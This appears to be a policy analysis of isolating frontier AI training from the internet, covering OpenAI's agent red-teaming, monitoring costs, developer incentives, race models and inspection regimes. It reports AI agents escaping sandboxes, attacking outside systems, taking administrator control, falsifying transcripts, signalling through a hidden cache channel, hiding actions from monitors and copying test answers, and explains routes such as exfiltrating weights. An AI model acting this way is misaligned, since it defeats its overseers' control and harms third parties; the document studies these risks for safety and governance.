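The known harm was trivial compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but the case is informative because the task had nothing to do with hacking. It also fits the earlier pattern of agents probing their surroundings when an expected tool was missing. Gaps in a stored copy of the web therefore weaken security as well as capability, because a persistent model may look elsewhere when a search fails.

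### Agents as attackers

OpenAI paused frontier training and had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents ran on the OpenAI models that the company considers most capable at hacking, and they received code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries and communicating with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Business Standard says the exercise used a vast amount of computing power, but the press reports give no figure.

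The agents were given the plans, which made this a harder test of the design than an ordinary training run, in which a model would have to discover the layout itself. They found weaknesses under all three goals.

| Goal | What the agents found | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the internet | Flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection, giving limited access | Patched software, tightened network restrictions and informed vendors |
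| Cross security boundaries | Ways out of the virtual machines | Reported and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products |
| Signal to separated agents | A hidden channel through a processor's cache, its small fast memory | Added monitoring checks for attempts to collaborate |

The signalling result is a modern example of Lampson's covert channels. Guillotine's separate processors and memory would remove many of these channels. OpenAI added checks to detect agents that try to collaborate. These are cheaper than separate hardware, but they can miss a signal that separate hardware would have prevented.

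One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many web programs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew that it created a security flaw, but nobody had released a new version. Updated versions came out after OpenAI reported the problem, so other Brotli users also benefited from OpenAI's testing. The case also shows that a container's security depends on ordinary software that its owner did not write.

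OpenAI's main conclusion, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a weaker claim than that no route existed, because it allows for routes that are hard to exploit and for easy ones that the monitors would detect. Flaws in the remaining services had given the agents limited internet access, so the claim depends heavily on the monitoring.

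The independent evidence about the monitoring is not reassuring. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's conclusion may still be correct, because the review came before it, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

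An alarm also has to lead to a stop. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaced suspicious activity, which comes on top of the 30 minutes that staff have to rule out a false alarm. In that hour, a link carrying 1 megabit per second (an invented figure) could send out 450 megabytes:

1,000,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 450 million bytes.

That is less than 1/2,000 of the size of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, so the weights would be fairly safe. But an agent needs far less than that to send out stolen passwords or start an attack on another company.

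If a red team failed to escape, the result would also be hard to interpret without the number of attempts. When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the rule of three). After a thousand failures, the rate could be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate 10,000 determined agents would produce about 30 escapes. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym alone. Most agents in training never try to escape, so the real risk is lower, but a red team still has to be very large to stand in for a training run.

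OpenAI designed this test, ran it with its own models and reported the results. The attackers were also existing models, while a training run is meant to produce a better one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the halt, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend attacking the container with checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through the same run. Each new test would then use an attacker nearly as capable as the model inside. The guidelines also call for testing every service a model could access, including the stored web pages, and for keeping transcripts that agents cannot alter.

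OpenAI has since made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. Red-teaming is more useful this way because a bad result can now stop a run, though OpenAI still judges the results itself.

### What it has cost

OpenAI has disclosed more about costs than developers usually do, though it has not put a total on them.

| Cost | Reported size | Does it continue? |
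|---|---|---|
| August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | No |
| Moving research to safer environments | "A significant number" of Astra workloads still paused on 18 August | Until each one meets the new standard |
| September halt | 11 days for the most capable models | No |
| Monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored | Yes |
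| Red-teaming | "Substantial compute", amount not given | Yes |
| Offline world | Not given | Yes, if the copy is to stay current |

The first interruption began right after OpenAI discovered its role in the July attack, when the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the other workloads one at a time, putting safety research first. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that the second interruption lasted 11 days, which fits a halt from 20 September to 1 October.

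Together the two pauses come to 25 days. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 to 15 points a year, so even a complete stop of that length would cost about one point:

14.5 × 25/365 ≈ 1.0.

For comparison, a site that can use only open-weight models starts about eight points behind. The one-point estimate is rough. It is too high because OpenAI did not stop all its research, but some workloads stayed paused for longer than either interruption, which would make it too low. OpenAI also used the pauses to improve monitoring and collect evidence about the models' behaviour, so isolation accounts for only part of the delay.

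Monitoring is the larger burden in the long run. If it adds 20% to the cost of inference (running a model to produce output), a fixed budget buys 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83% as much inference, so a model gets about 17% fewer practice attempts. The effect on a whole training run is smaller, because adjusting the model's weights also takes computing power. OpenAI keeps the overhead down by checking in stages. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower investigators that use more. The 20% is an average, and OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between workloads.

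An air-gapped site would also need monitoring, but OpenAI's monitors need to be more reliable because it has kept links that only the monitors and filters protect.

The "great cost and delays" that OpenAI acknowledged in August do not include the September halt or the computing power it has used for red-teaming since.

### What stored pages may fail to teach

People in the field had long considered it difficult and costly to isolate frontier training completely, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. It seemed especially awkward for models meant to use the web. OpenAI now says that its models can learn to browse, search and use applications offline, and it has trained them this way since 1 October. Offline training of web-using models is therefore possible, but none of the press reports on the announcement mentions a comparison with models trained online.

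Training a model to search may well work offline. In the fixed-collection tests described earlier, models found obscure facts well when the collection contained them. A developer can also choose training questions that its stored pages can answer, whereas ordinary users may ask questions that those pages can't answer.

Stored pages are less suited to teaching a model to act. A copy of an airline's website records what the page looked like, but it does not respond when someone chooses a seat. The developer has to build a working imitation, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI uses simulated online environments alongside the stored pages. Imitations are likely to be tidier than real sites, which change their layout without warning, reject valid cards, time out during payment and show advertisements designed to mislead. A model that has rarely met these problems may handle them badly, for example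 by repeating a purchase because it could not tell that the first one went through.

A model trained offline could also learn that careless actions do no harm, because nothing it does there affects a real person. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude attacked real systems partly because it believed they were simulated. A model that has practised only on copied sites might have more reason to make the same mistake when it first uses the live web, though that is conjecture. A developer could counter the risk by penalising a harmful action on a copied site as severely as the same action on a real one. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test and setting a limit beyond which training or release cannot go ahead.

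The cleanest way to measure what a model loses by training offline would be to train two copies, one on the live web and one on stored pages, and compare them on real tasks. That would double the cost and recreate the danger that offline training is meant to avoid. A cheaper check is to train one model offline and compare its results on imitation sites with its results on a few real sites whose owners have agreed to take part. This would show how well the imitations prepare a model for real sites, but not how much better live training would have been.

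Such a check needs some live access. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", but does not name the exceptions. Likely exceptions include tests with answers that change daily and tests of real purchases. The hardest to give up are safety tests of whether a model treats real sites and people as carefully as it treats imitations. A company that bans live access from all its evaluations, as Anthropic has done, has to leave such tests to outside institutes or postpone them until its own staff use the model. AISI's experience in July shows that leaving them to outside institutes also carries risks.

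A developer could reduce the risk by allowing a model only to request pages from a short list of approved sites, or by having a person approve each outgoing action. Approval would lengthen a test from minutes to hours, which is tolerable for a few dozen final tests but not for the thousands of attempts in a training run.

### Whether to go all the way to an air gap

If nearly every remaining link had a flaw, the obvious remedy is to remove them. Steven Adler raised the main objection, which is about moving research teams to the data centres. He also doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

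An anonymous OpenAI security engineer described in September why training offline would be a large burden. Training uses many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments used to train models. The engineer complained that almost every post they made drew five to ten comments asking why the company did not simply disconnect its models. Even so, the engineer called sandboxing a tractable problem.

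Adler is probably right that the cost would be high, but a company could isolate training without moving its researchers. It could run private lines between its offices and data centres, and connect that network to nothing else. Governments do something similar for classified work. Researchers would keep a second computer for the internet and carry files between the two under supervision. The network would still count as air-gapped, although it would be as exposed to infected drives as the networks that agent.btz entered.

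Some of the remaining links could become one-way. Metrics and logs mostly need to leave the cluster, so a data diode could send them out without letting anything back in. An agent might hide a message in the logs, but it could not receive a reply from an outside server, and breaking into a server usually requires two-way communication. Authentication also requires two-way communication, so the company would have to run that service inside the cluster. This would be stricter than the current setup and less disruptive than a full air gap, though staff could no longer stop or adjust a run from outside.

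Adler's point about acting alone depends on which harm isolation is meant to prevent. One company's air gap, while its competitors stay connected, does little to reduce the risk that some laboratory will lose control of a dangerous system. But an air gap at OpenAI would stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, whatever its competitors do. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Those organisations bear the harm while OpenAI would pay for the air gap, so a calculation based only on the company's own costs and benefits will undervalue it.

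The case for an air gap is therefore strongest for cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off, and it is limited to them. These tests are the most dangerous work a laboratory does with its models, and they need few outside resources. Staff could carry in the software packages for a test like ExploitGym on a drive, run the test in a disconnected cluster and read the results there. A small team could do this without moving thousands of researchers. OpenAI already reserves its strictest safeguards for cyber-related workloads and for Astra, so it has largely identified the work to isolate. But the escape of 20 September, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, happened during an ordinary search task, so a disconnected test site would not have prevented it.

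### After the sandbox

OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those improvements would be. Until then, it has set itself the demanding standard of always being able to prevent a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. The September escape would probably count as a near miss under that wording, because the access was unauthorised but limited.

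On 18 November the company described a system it has built, called Control Room, which can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own working off switch. This should fix part of what went wrong on 20 September, when the automatic stop failed. It does not shorten the time that monitors and people take to decide that a stop is necessary.

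Isolation also loosens after training. Once OpenAI's employees start using a new model for their own work, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. OpenAI says it relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave, and increasingly on the model's alignment and other controls afterwards. Each step has to pass a safety review.

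The same post concludes from the Hugging Face incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models", a lesson that also applies to training. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

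## Developers' incentives and means to undo isolation

OpenAI now wants the limits on its agents to hold even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts" to breach them, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. That standard covers attacks by the agents, but OpenAI set the limits and can still change them. Any developer can do the same with its own systems, so whether isolation lasts depends partly on what the developer would gain by ending it and whether anyone else could object.

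### How a developer can undo isolation

The easiest way for a developer to undo isolation is to change the settings. On a cluster with managed outside links, the developer's own administrators write the rules that block traffic, and they can rewrite them in minutes. Ordinary work gives them reasons to do so. One researcher needs a software package, and another needs to test a model on a live website. Each exception can look sensible by itself, so isolation can end without anyone deciding to end it.

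To reconnect a system at an air-gapped site, someone has to install a cable or a wireless card. This takes time and leaves physical evidence, but the developer can still do it because it owns the hardware and employs the people who guard it.

A developer can also leave the isolated system in place and copy its weights to a connected machine. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example fits on a pocket-sized drive. The copy has the same abilities without the restrictions, while the original remains isolated and its logs stay clean.

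Finally, a developer can, even in good faith, call a system isolated while some links remain. In a talk reported in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan pointed out that OpenAI's isolation in July was a software setting on a shared cloud computer, not a physical disconnection. OpenAI has since disclosed that its offline training keeps some outside connections, but a customer who reads only "no internet access" would not know that. Robot owners can be misled in the same way, since the Unitree G1 sent regular reports to outside servers without notifying its user.

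Internal procedures make these steps harder but leave the final decision with management. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

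A developer could make it harder for itself to undo isolation by giving outsiders shares of the key to its model's weights. In a footnote to its 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI mentions that the authorities that vouch for websites can protect their most important keys by keeping them permanently offline and splitting each into pieces, so that several parties have to combine their pieces to use the key. A developer could encrypt its weights and divide the key among five outside organisations, so that at least three would have to agree before the model could run on another machine.

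The chips that train a model need its weights in usable form, so the developer could save a copy before encrypting them. Splitting the key would therefore work only if outsiders also controlled what left those chips from the start of training. The same OpenAI post proposes chips that decrypt weights only for authorised parties. That would help against thieves, but the developer decides who is authorised.

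### What a developer gains by connecting

OpenAI also says in its post that it does not lock its weights away like those keys because "nearly all of the societal utility of model weights stems from their online use". Customers need to send requests to the model, and researchers need to load it onto their own computers to develop the next one.

This is a good argument against keeping weights offline, though the company making it sells online access and overlooks the governments that pay for offline versions. It is a much weaker argument for letting the model reach the internet, because a chatbot can receive questions through one narrow service and have no route to any other computer.

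*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), makes the best-known case for letting a system act for itself. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent takes the action itself. Karnofsky thought that a very capable tool could be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent. Gwern replied that agents would be more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

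The argument about profit rests on Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the time. A gatekeeper's check is one of those other steps. Suppose a model spends 50 minutes on a task and a gatekeeper spends 10 minutes checking the result. Removing the gatekeeper saves a sixth of the time. If the next model works ten times as fast, it needs 5 minutes while the gatekeeper still needs 10, so removing the gatekeeper makes the whole job three times as fast. Developers are therefore more tempted to remove the gatekeeper as models improve, even though a bad answer from a better model could do more damage.

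Gatekeepers may also become less useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

According to the argument about intelligence, an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose what to read next, which experiment to run and how long to think. In the offline search tests described earlier, models scored far higher on difficult questions when they could decide what to look up, which is consistent with this argument.

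Gwern was largely right about profit, as the leading companies now sell agents. The record on intelligence is more mixed, because current models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting stored text, which involves no actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes Issa Fulford of OpenAI, who called the data used to train the company's 2025 agent through trial and error "minuscule" compared with the data from the text-prediction stage.

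Neither argument shows that an agent needs the internet. Many of the useful actions on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, such as choosing which data to learn from. An agent in an air-gapped building can still write code, run it and search a local library. The commercial pressure to connect comes mainly from tasks done on other people's systems, such as booking, buying and repairing. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there".

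An isolated system could add to the pressure to connect it just by answering a question well. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner already has. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. The gatekeeper would then be reading a well-argued case for connecting the system that the system itself wrote, and its claims about the profits might be correct.

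### Who pays for an accident

Suppose, using invented figures, that connecting a model to the internet adds 30 units of revenue but creates a 1% chance of an accident that does 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units, which exceeds the added revenue. Whether the developer gains by connecting the model depends on how much of that harm it would bear.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Its expected loss | Its revenue from connecting | Its expected gain |
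|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 30 | 20, so it connects |
| Three tenths | 30 | 30 | 0, so it has no reason either way |
| All of it | 100 | 30 | –70, so it stays isolated |

A law that makes developers pay for the damage raises their share of the cost, but a company cannot lose more than it has. If this developer is worth 2,000 units, the accident would cost it at most 2,000, for an expected loss of 20, so it would connect even if the law held it responsible for all the damage. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer able to cover the full 10,000 would charge at least 100 in advance.

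Optimism about accidents has the same effect as bearing only a small share of the harm. A developer that would bear all the harm but puts the chance of an accident at 0.2% also expects to lose 20 units, so it connects the system.

It is unclear how large a share AI companies would bear today. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said a laboratory whose model caused damage would face "incredible" legal liability. It also reports that an AI safety bill proposed by Anthropic would take effect only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The known harm from the 2026 incidents was far smaller, so most accidents of that kind would probably fall outside such a law.

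Competition can outweigh even full liability. If a rival connects its model, the isolated developer may lose existing customers as well as miss out on new ones. Suppose it would lose 80 units of current sales. Connecting is then worth 30 + 80 = 110 units, more than the 100 it expects to lose if it has to pay for all the harm, so it connects.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

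1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins the race.
3. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

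Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1 out of n cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

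When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. The teams create this risk even though each rates a disaster as the worst possible outcome.

The risk falls a great deal when teams are less hostile to each other. If e is 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%. The risk rises when teams know more about each other. If both teams in the two-team race know how capable each of them is, the risk is 67% instead of 50%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to take less care over safety to stay ahead. This is a reason to be careful about publishing how capable a model is, but not about publishing how well it is isolated, since the extra information in the calculation concerns only capability.

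The model has one race and one winner, whereas real developers release new AI models every few months and keep many of their customers when a rival pulls ahead. It still helps show which precautions a race puts under the most pressure. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so teams have little reason to give up safety. Isolated training may be close to this case, since OpenAI's two interruptions together set it back roughly one point on Epoch AI's index. Selling a model that cannot reach the internet would put a developer at a far greater disadvantage.

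### Isolated in training, connected when sold

Isolating a model during training protects the developer as well as everyone else. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's research clusters and falsified entries in some of their transcripts. An escape also leads to investigations and lost training time. The developer therefore bears much of the harm, which is what makes isolation worthwhile in the example above.

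Once a model is for sale, a developer that isolates it loses customers, while much of the harm from a connected agent falls on the owners of the websites and accounts the agent uses. Incentives alone would lead a developer to isolate its training and connect its products. OpenAI does both, and many of its recent models are meant to power web agents such as Dots, according to Engadget.

OpenAI worked in a similar way before it had any policy of offline training. According to The Decoder, it trained its 2025 ChatGPT agent across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Team member Casey Chu compared this in an interview to locking the model in a room with its tools and letting it experiment. The training was meant to prepare the model for work outside that room, and Fulford said the team works backwards from what customers will use the agent for.

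Developers have better reasons than profit to train a model offline before releasing it. By the time the model goes on sale, its developer has watched it for months and can add filters and monitoring. But offline training does little to prevent harm after release, and it may hide a problem. A model that behaves well in training because it can't reach anything of value may behave differently once it can.

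A company's incentive to loosen isolation may be strongest between training and sale, when its own staff use the new model. The company gets faster research, and no customer or regulator sees how it runs the model. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning are research fellows who have written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

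### What developers have done so far

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, which is the clearest evidence against relying on restraint. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change has some logic, because a company that pauses in a close race may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the new pledge doesn't apply in a close race, when it is most needed because the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

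Developers then behaved more cautiously than that change suggested. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI interrupted its training twice, and that after the first interruption it kept its largest planned run on hold even when smaller ones had resumed. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not directly pass on the cost of its extra monitoring to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic, no longer bound by its old pledge, also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

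OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up sales of a product to avoid a risk that would have fallen partly on other people. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

All of these decisions except Anthropic's change of policy came after the attack on Hugging Face, when both companies were under close public scrutiny. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and customers might sue. The pauses therefore show that developers will hold back when they expect much of the harm from an accident to fall on them, but they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if nobody outside the company could see the risk.

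Multiple employees of frontier AI companies feared that their executives would choose profit over safety, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and relayed by Tom's Hardware. The employees are anonymous and may not be typical, but they know more about these decisions than outsiders do.

Restraint at two companies would not cover the whole industry. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had breached another company because of a mistake in a test setup, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox's limits and copied the answers to its test from the code-sharing site GitHub.

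### Whether anyone can require isolation

InfoCom's article describes an open letter about these incidents with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The non-binding letter asks organisations that develop, run or test models capable of cyberattacks to disconnect those models from the internet as the initial default. It also calls for an international body to set containment standards and for a public record of failures.

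Four other checks have more formal backing, although two of them are voluntary.

| Check | Legal force | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | None; Anthropic and OpenAI have made pledges | Outside evaluators who work inside the company |
| Illinois audits | State law, from 2028 | Audits by an outside party |
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines | Official powers to demand information and evaluate models |
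| White House accord | None; six companies have signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

None of these laws appears to require an air gap or offline training. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, but it lets them choose the method. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. This power could change a developer's decision because it threatens the revenue that makes connecting a model attractive. It is less useful against a model that a company keeps for its own staff outside Europe.

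Audits have a different weakness, which is that an auditor who compares a company with its own safety policy can object if it breaks a promise to isolate its models, but not if it never made the promise or withdrew it first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the safety policies that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and points out that new laws increasingly build those policies into their reporting requirements. OpenAI has published a document of this kind to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice.

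Embedded evaluators could see more because they would be on site every day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Their value will depend on the terms. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days at OpenAI and a list of seven questions. Evaluators who can stay only as long as the company likes their findings would have their own incentive to soften them.

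The White House accord is the weakest of the four as a restraint. Tom's Hardware says the companies promised to "self-police", but nobody can enforce that promise in court.

Governments require physical isolation in some other fields. According to Vaughan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to separate their reactor safety systems from outside communications with a data diode or an air gap. Plant operators can accept this rule more easily than AI developers could because a reactor's safety system has no online customers. Developers would resist a similar rule for AI least if it covered only work that earns little from being connected, such as the cybersecurity tests that led to the open letter.

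### What an inspector could verify

A rule that required isolation would also need inspectors who could tell whether a site was isolated. Much of that work is easier than judging what a model intends.

| What to inspect | How | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Trace every cable from the machines to where it ends | A cable that staff plug in after the visit |
| Radios | Open a sample of machines and scan for signals | A wireless card that is switched off during the scan |
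| Traffic logs | Look for connections to outside addresses over past months | Entries that someone has deleted or altered |
| Data diodes | Try to send data in the forbidden direction | A second path that goes around the diode |
| Hardware inventory | Compare the machines on site with purchase records | Machines that the company rents or keeps elsewhere |

An inspector should not rely on the company's own logs, since staff or an AI agent with enough control could have edited them. Attaching the inspector's own recording device to every line leaving the building would be safer. Tamper-evident seals on unused sockets would show whether anyone had opened a socket between visits.

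Occasional visits alone can't reliably detect whether a company is connecting an isolated cluster. If the company connects it 5% of the time, one surprise visit has a 5% chance of finding the link in use. Twelve independent surprise visits a year have a 46% chance of finding the link in use at least once (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46).

The chance of detection determines how large a fine must be to remove the gain from connecting. In the earlier example, a developer that bore a tenth of the harm expected to gain 20 units by connecting. With a 46% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed about 43 units (20 ÷ 0.46). With a 5% chance, it would have to exceed 400.

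Even a perfect inspection of one building cannot rule out a second copy of the model somewhere else, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The copy also needs little equipment. The same trillion-weight model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes). If a company had 100,000 chips, an inspector would have to account for more than 99.992% of them to be sure that no such server was missing.

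A developer that broke the rules to sell access to an isolated model would need many servers to reach millions of customers, and it would have to offer the model publicly, where anyone could notice it. Inspectors are therefore more likely to miss a secret copy that a company runs for its own researchers. They would probably need an employee to tell them about it, so legal protection for such employees may help inspectors find a secret copy more than another visit to the isolated building would.
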